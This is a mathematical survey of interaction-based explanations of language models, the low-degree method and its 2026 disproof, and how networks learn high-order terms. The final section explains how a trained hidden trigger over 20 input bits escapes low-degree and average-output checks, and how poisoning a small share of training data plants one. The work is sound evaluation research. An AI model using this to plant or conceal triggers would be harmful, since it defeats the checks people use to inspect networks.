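Tens of thousands of queries per prompt are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. In other words, if a set of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. The method has four steps:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks. The experiments used between 2n log₂n and 8n log₂n of them, which for 100 words is about 1,300 to 5,300.
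2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. This is a collection of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a Fourier expansion. If a tree splits on word i and predicts g when the word is present and h when it is masked, its output is (g + h)/2 + xᵢ(g − h)/2. Applying this rule at every split gives all the coefficients.
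4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it helps, refit them by regression. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full expansion.

To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and measured what fraction of each set's subsets with one fewer feature were also in this group. The average was above 80% for both a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They obtained the coefficients with SPEX, so the test covers only interactions of up to five features.

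One reason to expect some hierarchy is that a phrase that affects the score only when all its words are present is perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier basis. For a three-word phrase, the indicator that all three words are present is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8, which has the same coefficient, 1/8, on all eight subsets of the phrase.

Decision trees rely on this structure because they choose one split at a time. For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₁ improves the prediction immediately. Within each branch, x₂ then has its own effect, followed by x₃. For a parity of five words without lower-order terms, no single split changes the average output, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first four splits. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on a synthetic function made of ten random five-word parities. They warn that when the trees fit the model badly, the interactions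 may not represent its reasoning.

The main experiments used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. For the question-answering tasks, the paper's main text lists two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but its appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. Across tasks and query budgets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO with only single-feature terms. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets. Including the time for both queries and fitting, ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images.

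Even when the trees fit the model well, their interactions can differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate the difference from the same queries and add it back. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction can also make the estimates worse. For Shapley interactions among k of n features, its variance can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries. With 100 words, correcting three-way interactions therefore takes far more than 10,000 queries. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. On an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 features, it made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

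### Sparse does not mean low-degree

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a summary of this research, lists sparsity and low degree as separate observations. A function can have either property without the other. The parity of 50 words has one nonzero coefficient but degree 50, while a weighted sum of 100 words has degree one but 100 coefficients.

The faithfulness scores provide some direct evidence on degree. The truncated Fourier expansion fits at least as well as any other polynomial of the same degree, so each score is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on the share of the variance at or below the fitted polynomial's degree. At least 90% of the variance for reviews of 32 to 63 words is therefore at degrees one and two. SPEX cannot return sets of more than five words, so its score of 0.71 on the longest reviews means that at least 71%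 of the variance is at degree five or below. The other 29% could come from higher degrees or from many small low-degree terms that SPEX missed. Measuring noise stability on pairs of masks would help distinguish these possibilities.

HotpotQA provides the clearest evidence against a very low degree. For prompts of up to 14 sentences, there were more queries than possible masks, so the regressions should be close to the best possible fits. For the shortest prompts, the linear fit still explained only 38% of the variance, and about 16% seems to lie above degree four. This is plausible for questions whose answers depend on several sentences together. Because of the limit of five, the interactions SPEX finds cannot by themselves show that larger ones are rare.

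### Studies of AND and OR interactions

Another group of studies uses a different basis, made up of AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction adds a fixed amount to the score when all the words in a set S are present, and an OR interaction adds a fixed amount when at least one of them is present. The AND interaction for S is an alternating sum of the model's outputs when only the words in each subset of S are left unmasked.

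Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, apply this method to 50 open-source models on multiple-choice questions. They treat the words of the question and the options as features, query every possible mask and calculate all the interactions. The largest 3% or 5% of the interactions closely reproduced the output on every masked input. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) describes a similar check with BERT on 15-token sentences.

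One example question from Qin and colleagues has 13 words, including the options, which gives 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible interactions. The top 3% would still be about 490 interactions, more than the 378 coefficients in a complete polynomial of degree three in 13 variables. The theorem that a full set of interactions matches every output holds for any function of n bits, so it isn't specific to language models. The method can also divide each output between the AND and OR parts in whatever way makes the interactions sparsest, which gives it one adjustable number per mask.

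Other studies report smaller numbers. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, report that a prompt usually has 50 to 150 interactions. They compared 15 models, from BERT to Gemma 3, on financial text and Wikipedia. Interactions shared by two models tended to involve few words and to raise the target word's score. Those found in only one model more often involved many words, and their positive and negative effects largely canceled out on the full prompt. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, found that roughly the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning mostly removed high-order interactions that canceled in this way, and that further fine-tuning added new ones.

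Lou et al. and Zhang et al. regard these high-order interactions as noise or overfitting. That may be right, but the choice of basis also makes high-order terms look noisy. An AND interaction among ten words is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs produce an error 32 times as large in the interaction. A Fourier coefficient is an average over outputs, which reduces the errors. Sparsity also depends on the basis. An AND of ten words has one nonzero interaction but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, while the parity of ten words has 1,024 nonzero interactions but one nonzero Fourier coefficient.

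Interactions can also change when only the formatting of a prompt changes. Qin and colleagues altered details such as capital letters and separators. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size, even when the model gave the same answer. Interactions among few words were the most stable. A polynomial fitted to one version of a prompt may therefore fit a reformatted version poorly.

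### Masked prompts and real prompts

The main objection to all these methods is that a prompt with half its words missing is unlike the model's training text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that such text makes explanations unstable and the credit given to individual words misleading. The result also depends on how we hide a word, because each way of hiding it defines a different function f, with its own mean and coefficients. SPEX inserts a token that stands for an unknown word, while Lou and colleagues replace the word's internal vector with a neutral one. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) points out that a mask token signals to the model that something is hidden, whereas deleting the word does not.

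One response is to have a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* does this and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random masking. The Fourier method still applies if we choose independently which words to replace, because the parities then stay orthogonal. The function we estimate becomes an average over possible replacements, so each query is noisier and the answer depends on the model that supplies the replacements.

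Random subsets are a natural choice for some questions. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They treated the training images as the features, so every mask defined an ordinary, smaller training set.

We can also use masks to find an interaction and then test it on normal text. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This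 is evidence that the interaction also holds in unmasked prompts. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the trolley words matter at all.

A polynomial can have high faithfulness on random masks and still be inaccurate on the full prompt. Suppose a score has variance 1 over random masks, and a ten-word phrase adds 1 to it only when complete. The phrase is complete in one mask out of 1,024, so a polynomial that ignores it misses just 0.1% of the variance but is wrong by one standard deviation on the full prompt. With a 20-word phrase, the chance that none of 31,488 random masks keeps the whole phrase is about 97%. Rare hidden triggers present the same difficulty.

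We can get the score on the full prompt by running the model once. The average over real prompts differs from the mean over masks of one prompt, and estimating it from masked queries would require some account of how the function changes from prompt to prompt. One case where the two coincide is a prompt template with n slots, each filled independently with one of two natural phrases. If each bit selects a phrase instead of hiding a word, f̂(∅) is the model's average score over 2ⁿ readable prompts. This template average represents real use only if people choose those phrases equally often and independently.

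## What low-degree statistics cannot detect: the low-degree method in statistical inference

Statisticians and computer scientists also use low-degree polynomials to decide which of two distributions produced a piece of data. The low-degree method measures how far apart these polynomials' averages can be under the two distributions. It is relevant to output statistics because every low-degree polynomial can have the same average under two input distributions, while the same network's mean output differs greatly between them.

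### The low-degree advantage

Someone draws a string x of n bits from one of two known distributions, and we have to say which. The bits are pure noise under the null distribution Q and contain a hidden pattern under the planted distribution P. The most accurate test uses the likelihood ratio L(x), which is the probability of x under P divided by its probability under Q. But L can take too long to compute, because the pattern could be in any of an enormous number of places.

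The low-degree advantage measures how well polynomials can do instead. It is the largest difference in means that any polynomial f of degree at most D can achieve, in units of f's standard deviation under Q:

Adv_D = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q(f)

Suppose Q is the uniform distribution on ±1 bits. Then E_Q[f] is f̂(∅), and averaging the Fourier expansion under P gives

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ f̂(S) E_P[xˢ], summed over nonempty S.

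The variance under Q is the sum of f̂(S)² over the same sets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when each f̂(S) is proportional to E_P[xˢ], so

Adv_D² = Σ E_P[xˢ]², summed over sets S of size 1 to D.

The squared advantage is therefore the sum of the squared planted averages of all parities up to degree D. The best polynomial is the truncation of L − 1, because the Fourier coefficient of L on S is E_Q[L(x)xˢ], which equals E_P[xˢ]. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) gives the same formula for any null distribution with a known orthonormal basis, such as the Hermite polynomials for Gaussian data. Its sum includes the empty set, which adds 1 to the squared advantage.

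Take 100 independent bits that each have mean 0.1 under P. A parity of k bits then has a planted average of 0.1ᵏ. There are 100 single bits, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the squared advantage is 1.0 at degree one, 1.0 + 0.495 = 1.495 at degree two, and 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1 = 1.705 in full. The table compares this with the uniform distribution on strings of even parity, whose bits always multiply to +1:

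| Degree | Squared advantage, bits with mean 0.1 | Squared advantage, even parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.495 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.657 | 0 |
| 99 | 1.705 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.705 | 1 |

For the biased bits, most of the information is at low degree. The sum of the bits has mean 10 under P and 0 under Q, with a standard deviation of about 10 under both, so a test that compares the sum with 5 is wrong about 31% of the time. With 10,000 such bits, the means would be ten standard deviations apart and the test would almost never be wrong. In an even-parity string, like the earlier three-bit example, only the product of all the bits reveals the pattern.

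A large advantage does not guarantee a good test. Suppose that under P all 100 bits are +1 with probability 1%, and otherwise the string is uniform. Every parity then has a planted average of 0.01, and the 166,750 parities of degree one to three give a squared advantage of 16.7. The means of the best cubic polynomial are about four standard deviations apart, yet 99% of the planted strings contain nothing to detect. Wein therefore also considers the polynomial's standard deviation under P, which is very large in this example. If the advantage stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D can separate the means by many standard deviations under this stricter measure.

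A small advantage does not rule out every use of a low-degree polynomial either. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, point out that even when a polynomial's averages under P and Q match, some other statistic of the polynomial may still distinguish them. For example, the sum of the 100 bits in an even-parity string has the same mean and variance as under the uniform distribution, but it is always a multiple of 4, whereas the sum of 100 uniform bits is a multiple of 4 only half the time.

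### From matching moments to network averages

The formula for E_P[f] − E_Q[f] holds for any function of n bits, so f can be a fixed network and x its input. The formula then gives the change in the network's mean output when its inputs come from P instead of Q. This change depends jointly on the network's Fourier coefficients and the planted parity averages.

Terms up to degree D can change the mean by at most Adv_D times the standard deviation of the network's low-degree part. If P and Q have the same moments up to degree D, only the network's terms above degree D can change the mean. For even-parity inputs, the entire difference equals the network's coefficient on the product of all n bits. For majority, this coefficient was −0.5 in the three-bit example but is about 0.08 on 101 bits.

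An estimator that uses only the moments of the input distribution up to degree D must give the same answer for P and Q. If the network computes the parity of all its input bits, the correct answers for uniform and even-parity inputs are 0 and 1, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. More computation cannot help, because the moments the estimator uses are the same for both distributions.

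The low-degree method concerns distinguishing distributions and does not by itself bound the error of an estimate for one given network. A network whose relevant coefficients are zero has the same mean under both distributions, however easy they are to tell apart. An estimator may also use more information about P than its low-order moments. For example, if P is known to be uniform over inputs with even parity, the estimator can add the network's coefficient on all n bits to f̂(∅) and get the exact mean. Monte Carlo sampling is not limited to low-order moments either, because inputs drawn from P reflect its moments of every degree.

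Any network with outputs of ±1 can also be used as a test to distinguish P from Q. If its mean output is close to +1 under P and close to −1 under Q, running it once on the data almost always gives the right answer. So if no fast test can distinguish P from Q, no fast network can have such different means under the two distributions.

### Planted cliques and the origins of the method

The best-known application is the planted clique problem. Under the null distribution, a graph has n vertices and each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Under the planted distribution, we also choose each vertex with probability k/n and join every pair of chosen vertices, which creates a clique of about k vertices.

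Write each possible edge as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and consider the parity of a set of edges that touches v vertices. If we have chosen all v vertices, the parity is +1. Otherwise at least one of the edges is still an independent coin flip, so the average is 0. The planted average is therefore (k/n)ᵛ, and the set adds (k/n)²ᵛ to the squared advantage. In a graph with a million vertices, the totals for single edges and for triangles are:

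| Clique size k | All single edges | All triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 170,000 |

The change comes at about k = √n, which is 1,000 here. Wein cites proofs that when k grows as a power of n smaller than √n, polynomials fail at every degree that grows more slowly than (log n/log log n)². When k grows as a power of n larger than √n, counting the edges is enough. The best known polynomial-time algorithms also need k to be on the order of √n.

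Much smaller cliques are detectable in principle. A random graph on a million vertices has no clique larger than about 40, so an exhaustive search would reveal a planted clique of 100. But to check whether 40 particular vertices form a clique, we have to multiply the indicators of the 780 edges between them. This product is a polynomial of degree 780, so the search relies on interactions among hundreds of variables.

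Wein traces the method to research on the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly powerful algorithms based on convex optimization. Barak and co-authors proved that these algorithms cannot rule out cliques much smaller than √n in a random graph, and they analyzed low-degree polynomials in a central part of the proof. In 2017, Hopkins, working with Steurer and separately with a larger group, began to use the polynomial calculation on its own. Hopkins developed it in a 2018 thesis, and Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira presented the likelihood-ratio version that is now common in a 2019 survey.

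Researchers usually treat polynomials of degree about log n as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms. One reason is that such polynomials can approximate many tests based on a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose the noise eigenvalues of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix lie between −1 and 1, and a planted signal adds one eigenvalue of 1.1. The sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree p in the matrix entries. For even p, the noise contributes at most 1,000 to this sum and the signal contributes 1.1ᵖ, which is larger once p reaches 74. For a matrix with a million rows, p must reach 146, since the required degree grows with the logarithm of the matrix size.

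Low-degree predictions agree with the best known algorithms for dozens of problems, including finding communities in networks and recovering a sparse direction of high variance. This is partly because low-degree polynomials are closely related to other models of computation. In the statistical query model, an algorithm can request the average of a function over the data, with bounded error, but cannot see individual data points. This model covers standard analyses of gradient descent, which has difficulty learning parities of many bits. Under mild conditions, the usual lower-bound calculation for statistical queries is equivalent to the one for the low-degree advantage. The predictions can still differ. For some random constraint problems with a planted solution, statistical-query algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known fast algorithms.

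Approximate message passing is a family of algorithms, inspired by statistical physics, that repeatedly update estimates of hidden variables. In several settings, researchers have proved that constant-degree polynomials can approximate a fixed number of these updates. For a rank-one signal in a matrix of Gaussian noise, no constant-degree polynomial has a lower mean squared error than approximate message passing. But for some problems of inferring the label of a tree's root from the labels of its leaves, a related algorithm called belief propagation succeeds in cases where low-degree polynomials fail.

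### The low-degree conjecture

Hopkins proposed in the thesis that, for a broad class of problems, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of every polynomial-time algorithm. For graphs, the conjecture has four conditions:

1. Under the null distribution, every edge is an independent fair coin flip.
2. Relabeling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
3. The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some constant c > 0.
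4. Before the test, noise resamples each edge of the planted graph independently with a fixed probability ε.

The conclusion is that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the noisy planted graph from the null with error probability tending to zero.

Noise reduces the planted average of a degree-d parity by a factor of (1 − ε)ᵈ, as in the noise stability formula with ρ = 1 − ε. Resampling 10% of the bits in the earlier example lowers the full squared advantage of the 100 biased bits from 1.705 to 1.24. For the even-parity strings, it lowers the average of the one informative parity from 1 to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Noise thus removes most of the information that low-degree polynomials miss, which made the conjecture plausible.

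Without noise, the conjecture would be false. Wein gives the example of random equations modulo 2, each involving three of n unknown bits. The planted equations have a common solution, while the null equations have random right-hand sides. Gaussian elimination can distinguish the two once there are many more than n equations, but low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2). If a small constant fraction of the planted equations are wrong, Gaussian elimination no longer works, and researchers believe no fast algorithm succeeds with far fewer than n^(3/2) equations.

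Symmetry is necessary too, as Holmgren and Wein showed in 2021 with counterexamples based on error-correcting codes. In a suitable code, any small set of bits in a random codeword is exactly uniform, so the low-degree advantage is zero. But a fast decoder can tell a slightly corrupted codeword from a random string, which is usually far from every codeword. Shuffling the bits at random would satisfy a symmetry condition and prevent an ordinary decoder from working.

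Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a code that tolerates both noise and a random relabeling of the vertices. Polynomials up to a degree that is a fixed power of n have zero advantage in detecting their planted graphs. A stronger form of the conjecture, which matches higher degrees with longer running times, would then require a test to take time exponential in some power of n. Their test takes only n^(O(log n)) steps. It guesses the positions of about log n special rows of the graph's adjacency matrix and runs a decoder for each guess. The test disproved the stronger form, but its running time is more than polynomial, so the original conjecture remained open.

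### The rank test that disproved the polynomial-time version

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the original conjecture with a test that avoids this search. The construction relies on the difference between ordinary degree and degree in arithmetic modulo 2, where even the parity of all n bits has degree one.

Mao gives each vertex a hidden point of m bits, where m is proportional to log n. A fixed set of polynomials modulo 2, each of degree at most r, maps the point of vertex i to a longer list of bits vᵢ. The graph has an edge between vertices i and j when B(vᵢ, vⱼ) = 1, where B is a random function that is linear in each argument modulo 2. Randomly relabeling the vertices then provides the required symmetry.

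Mao proves that the hidden points can be chosen so that no small group of the lists adds up to zero modulo 2. The values of B on the pairs in any small group are then independent fair bits, so any D edges of the planted graph have the same distribution as D fair coin flips, for D up to a constant times (log n)^(r−1). The low-degree advantage is therefore exactly zero up to that degree, for any fixed integer r ≥ 3.

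The test works as follows:

1. Take a number of "anchor" vertices proportional to log n, and about √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, list its edges to the anchors as zeros and ones. Extend this list with the products of all groups of up to s entries, where s is also proportional to log n.
3. Use the extended lists as the columns of a matrix, and compute its rank modulo 2, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns.
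4. Answer "planted" if the rank is less than the number of columns.

In a null graph, the columns are linearly independent with high probability. In a planted graph without noise, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most r in the m bits of the other vertex's hidden point. A product of s edges therefore has degree at most rs. With suitable constants, the space of all such polynomials has dimension less than √n, so √n columns cannot be linearly independent.

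This dependence survives noise because each column relies on few edges. With 60 anchors and 2% of edges resampled, about 30% of the columns are intact, meaning none of their edges were resampled. The number of anchors grows only like log n, so if ε is small enough, the number of intact columns still exceeds the dimension of the space. The intact columns are then linearly dependent, and so is the full set of columns.

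The whole test takes on the order of n² steps, proportional to the size of the graph. Mao developed the final construction and the rank argument in discussions with GPT-5.6, after GPT-5.4 had replied that an earlier approach could not combine full relabeling symmetry with efficient decoding.

A network of polynomial size can carry out the same calculation and output +1 for "planted" and −1 for "null". Its mean output is then close to +1 on the noisy planted graphs and close to −1 on uniformly random graphs, even though every set of up to D edges has the same distribution in both cases. An estimator that used only the moments of these sets would give the same answer for both distributions, so it would be wrong by nearly 1 for at least one of them. Adding noise to the inputs and making them symmetric therefore does not ensure that a network's high-degree terms are negligible.

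Mao's distribution is artificial, however. The known fast method for generating it requires information computed in advance, and finding an example that a fast algorithm can generate without such information is an open problem. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture should exclude algebraic structure of this kind when an efficient test can still detect it after noise, but nobody has found a natural condition that does so.

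### What still follows from a low-degree bound

A stronger symmetry condition makes the conclusion true. Hsieh and colleagues consider strings of n bits whose distribution stays the same under every permutation of the bits. If the squared advantage over uniform bits is at most δ up to a degree of order (log n)/ε, then after noise at rate ε the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most a constant times

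δ/ε² + 1/(ε²√n).

When δ is small and n is large, no test can tell the distributions apart, however long it runs. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) includes a separate proof of this special case. The result also implies that if a network's output lies between −1 and 1, its means under the two distributions differ by at most twice this bound, whatever function the network computes.

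The proof works because a fully symmetric distribution on bits is determined by the distribution of the number of +1s, which reduces the problem to one dimension. Symmetry under relabeling a graph's vertices is much weaker. A graph with 10 vertices has 45 possible edges, which can be permuted in about 10⁵⁶ ways, but relabeling the vertices produces only 3.6 million of these permutations. The distribution of the number of edges therefore doesn't determine the distribution of the graph, and Mao's construction uses this freedom.

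Some guarantees hold with less symmetry if we restrict either the tests or the planted patterns. Chen and Li (2026), in *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests*, study symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise. They show that, for any planted distribution, if the advantage tends to zero at degree C log n for a large enough constant C, then no test that uses only the matrix's eigenvalues can succeed after noise is added. Tests that use the eigenvectors can still succeed. Chen and Li adapt Mao's code to construct matrices whose eigenvalues have exactly the null distribution but whose eigenvectors allow a polynomial-time test to detect the pattern.

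An earlier paper by Chen and Li (2026), *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, considers a fixed pattern hidden in a random graph whose average number of edges per vertex stays constant as the graph grows. If the pattern is sufficiently similar to a tree and the advantage tends to zero at a high enough degree, the noisy planted graph becomes indistinguishable from the null. The pattern does not need to resemble a tree when this average is at most one. For large enough averages, Chen and Li construct patterns that remain detectable after noise is added, even though the advantage tends to zero up to degree (log n)².

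Researchers still use the low-degree method to predict which problems are hard, but they now state the assumption more carefully. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* acknowledges the disproof but still counts the failure of low-degree polynomials among the strongest arguments for a computational barrier. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) calls this failure "one of the most convincing indications of a computational barrier".

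*On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) adopts a "working low-degree hypothesis" that covers only the models it studies. In these models, every pair of vertices has a Gaussian measurement, and a hidden subgraph raises the mean of some measurements by μ. The paper's theorems about polynomials hold unconditionally, but its conclusions about all polynomial-time tests depend on the hypothesis.

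They also explain why the known codes do not directly produce a counterexample in this setting. If we raised the mean by μ wherever the code has a 1, about half of the N measurements would change. Their sum would increase by about μN/2, while the noise in the sum has standard deviation √N. If μ√N is large, adding up the measurements is a degree-one test that detects the signal. If μ√N stays bounded, no test can reliably detect the signal, even with unlimited computation.

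## Trained networks and hidden triggers: when high-order interactions decide the answer

Low-degree polynomials fail on Mao's planted graphs, which use an elaborate code, but they can also fail on a much simpler function. Suppose a network outputs 1 when 20 particular input bits are all on, and 0 otherwise. This hidden trigger has almost no effect on the network's average output under uniform inputs, but it can dominate the average under other input distributions. Training can easily create such a trigger, and the guarantees for random networks do not cover it.

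### A trigger that needs 20 bits

Each bit is +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. The output is the product of the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2 over the 20 bits, so its expansion has 2²⁰ terms, each with coefficient 2⁻²⁰. The mean under uniform inputs is also 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 in 10 million.

If we cut the expansion at degree two, the mean squared error is less than one millionth. Always guessing zero is almost exactly as accurate, because the terms we kept hold only 0.02% of the function's mean square.

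Now suppose each bit is on with probability 0.9, so that it has mean 0.8. The trigger fires with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. To get the estimate from a truncated expansion, we replace each xᵢ with 0.8:

| Highest degree kept | Number of terms | Estimated firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 0.0074 |
| 9 | 431,910 | 0.074 |
| 12 | 910,596 | 0.115 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.122 |

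The answer comes from hundreds of thousands of terms that all have the same sign, most of them between degrees 6 and 12. Each term adds less than one in a million.

A small squared error under one distribution limits the error under another only if the two distributions are close. Let r be the difference between the function and its approximation, and let φ be the new probability of an input divided by the old one. The error in the mean under the new distribution is the average of φr under the old one. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its size is at most √E[φ²] times the root-mean-square of r, with both averages taken under the old distribution. If the old distribution is uniform over n ±1 bits and the new one draws each bit independently with mean μ, E[φ²] is (1 + μ²)ⁿ.

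With 20 bits and μ = 0.8, the multiplier √E[φ²] is about 141. The root-mean-square error is 0.00098, so the error in the new mean could be as large as 0.137. The actual error is 0.121, close to that limit because the new distribution puts its extra weight almost exactly where the polynomial is wrong. With 100 bits and the same μ, the multiplier is about 55 billion. With 100 bits and μ = 0.1, it is only 1.6, so a good fit does carry over to a mild shift.

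Anyone with a few dozen inputs from the new distribution can run the network on them and will almost certainly see the trigger fire. But people often have to judge a network before they know what inputs it will receive, and an attacker can turn on all 20 bits.

Access to the weights can help. One unit can compute this trigger as ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19). Treating the unit's input as Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.18 under the new distribution, much closer to the true value of 0.12 than the truncated polynomial's 0.00013. Under uniform inputs, the same method gives a rate about 11 times too high. A trigger is much harder to find if training has spread the calculation across many units.

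### How gradient descent reaches high-degree terms

Gradient descent changes each weight according to a signal: how strongly the change would reduce the current error. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) gives the size of this signal at the start of training. If the target is a product of k of the d inputs, the signal is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for the inputs in the product and d^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, the signal for the relevant inputs is about 1 when k = 1 but only 0.001 when k = 4. The network therefore tends to learn low-degree terms first.

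High-degree terms become easier to learn when lower-degree ones lead up to them. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Once a network has learned x₁, it can combine x₁ with x₂ to get the next term, and so on. Abbe and colleagues proved that a layer-by-layer training method learns such functions in polynomial time, and standard residual networks also learned them in experiments.

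*The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For two-layer networks and functions of a few inputs, this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning in a number of steps proportional to d. *SGD learning on neural networks* extends the idea to terms that add several new inputs at once. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, under the ordering that makes this number smallest. A function with leap k takes about d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 100 steps for the staircase above and a million for x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, although both functions have degree four.

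The 20-bit trigger has leap one, because its expansion contains every subset of the bits. But the theory assumes that the coefficients do not become tiny, and here each is about one millionth. The trigger would fire in only about one of a million uniform training examples. If someone makes it fire in 1% of the training examples, each of the 20 bits has a covariance of about 0.01 with the target, roughly 10,000 times the covariance under uniform inputs. Training can then learn the trigger quickly, and the trained network still looks almost constant on uniform inputs.

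A parity without lower-degree terms gives less warning before the network learns it. According to *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), Barak and co-authors found in 2022 that gradient descent gradually strengthens the correct parity, but performance doesn't improve until a sudden transition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities from suitable non-uniform inputs. Bias in the bits creates a low-degree signal by correlating the parity with individual bits. If 20 bits each have mean 0.8, their parity has a covariance of about 0.005 with each bit, compared with exactly 0 under uniform inputs.

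Recent work has qualified the idea that networks learn simple functions first. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) considers a target made up of each individual bit plus the parity of half the bits. This target satisfies the merged-staircase condition because the parity introduces no new inputs. But learning the individual bits barely helps with learning the parity, which remains hard for statistical-query methods and some forms of gradient descent. For a staircase to be useful, each new term has to be built from a small number of earlier ones.

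The number of Fourier terms also doesn't reliably indicate how hard a function is to learn. *Learning complexity of many-body quantum sign structures* (2025) trained networks on truncated Fourier expansions of functions from quantum physics. Adding terms made the target harder to learn up to about 100 terms, and easier beyond that.

Noise in the training inputs favors low degrees for a different reason. If y is a noisy copy of x with correlation ρ, the best prediction of f(x) from y is the sum over S of ρ^|S| f̂(S)yˢ, where |S| is the number of bits in S. High-degree terms shrink the most, so the function that predicts best on noisy data can differ from f. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on noisy inputs tended to learn the function that did best on noisy validation data, and in several experiments they did not recover f.

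More data can instead lead a network to learn complex features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network adopts a complex feature once the feature shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the feature itself. For example, it takes about 138 bits to specify which 20 of 1,000 inputs form a trigger. If knowing the trigger saves 10 bits on each example that contains it, 14 such examples are enough to justify learning it, however large the rest of the dataset is.

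*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes evidence that, in language models, deep transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. *Position* (2026) reviews similar findings, including evidence that language models learn to predict from the previous word early in training. It also offers another explanation, that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and natural data may contain many frequent low-order patterns. If so, a network trained on data with frequent high-order patterns would learn in a different order. Under either explanation, the order in which a network learns terms does not limit the degree it eventually reaches.

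### Why cumulant propagation loses its guarantee

The error bounds of Wu and colleagues hold on average over random weights. In a random network, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the cumulants they multiply, so most contributions from higher-order cumulants cancel. Training can set the signs so that these contributions add up.

If a very wide hidden layer has random weights and biases and only the next layer is trained, suitable weights can make a pre-activation in that next layer almost exactly f = x₁x₂x₃x₄, where the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. This product has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0, so its cumulants match those of a standard Gaussian up to order three. But its fourth cumulant is 78 and its sixth is 49,440. A unit that sums 256 ReLU outputs with random weights, scaled to the same variance, would typically have a fourth cumulant of around 0.03.

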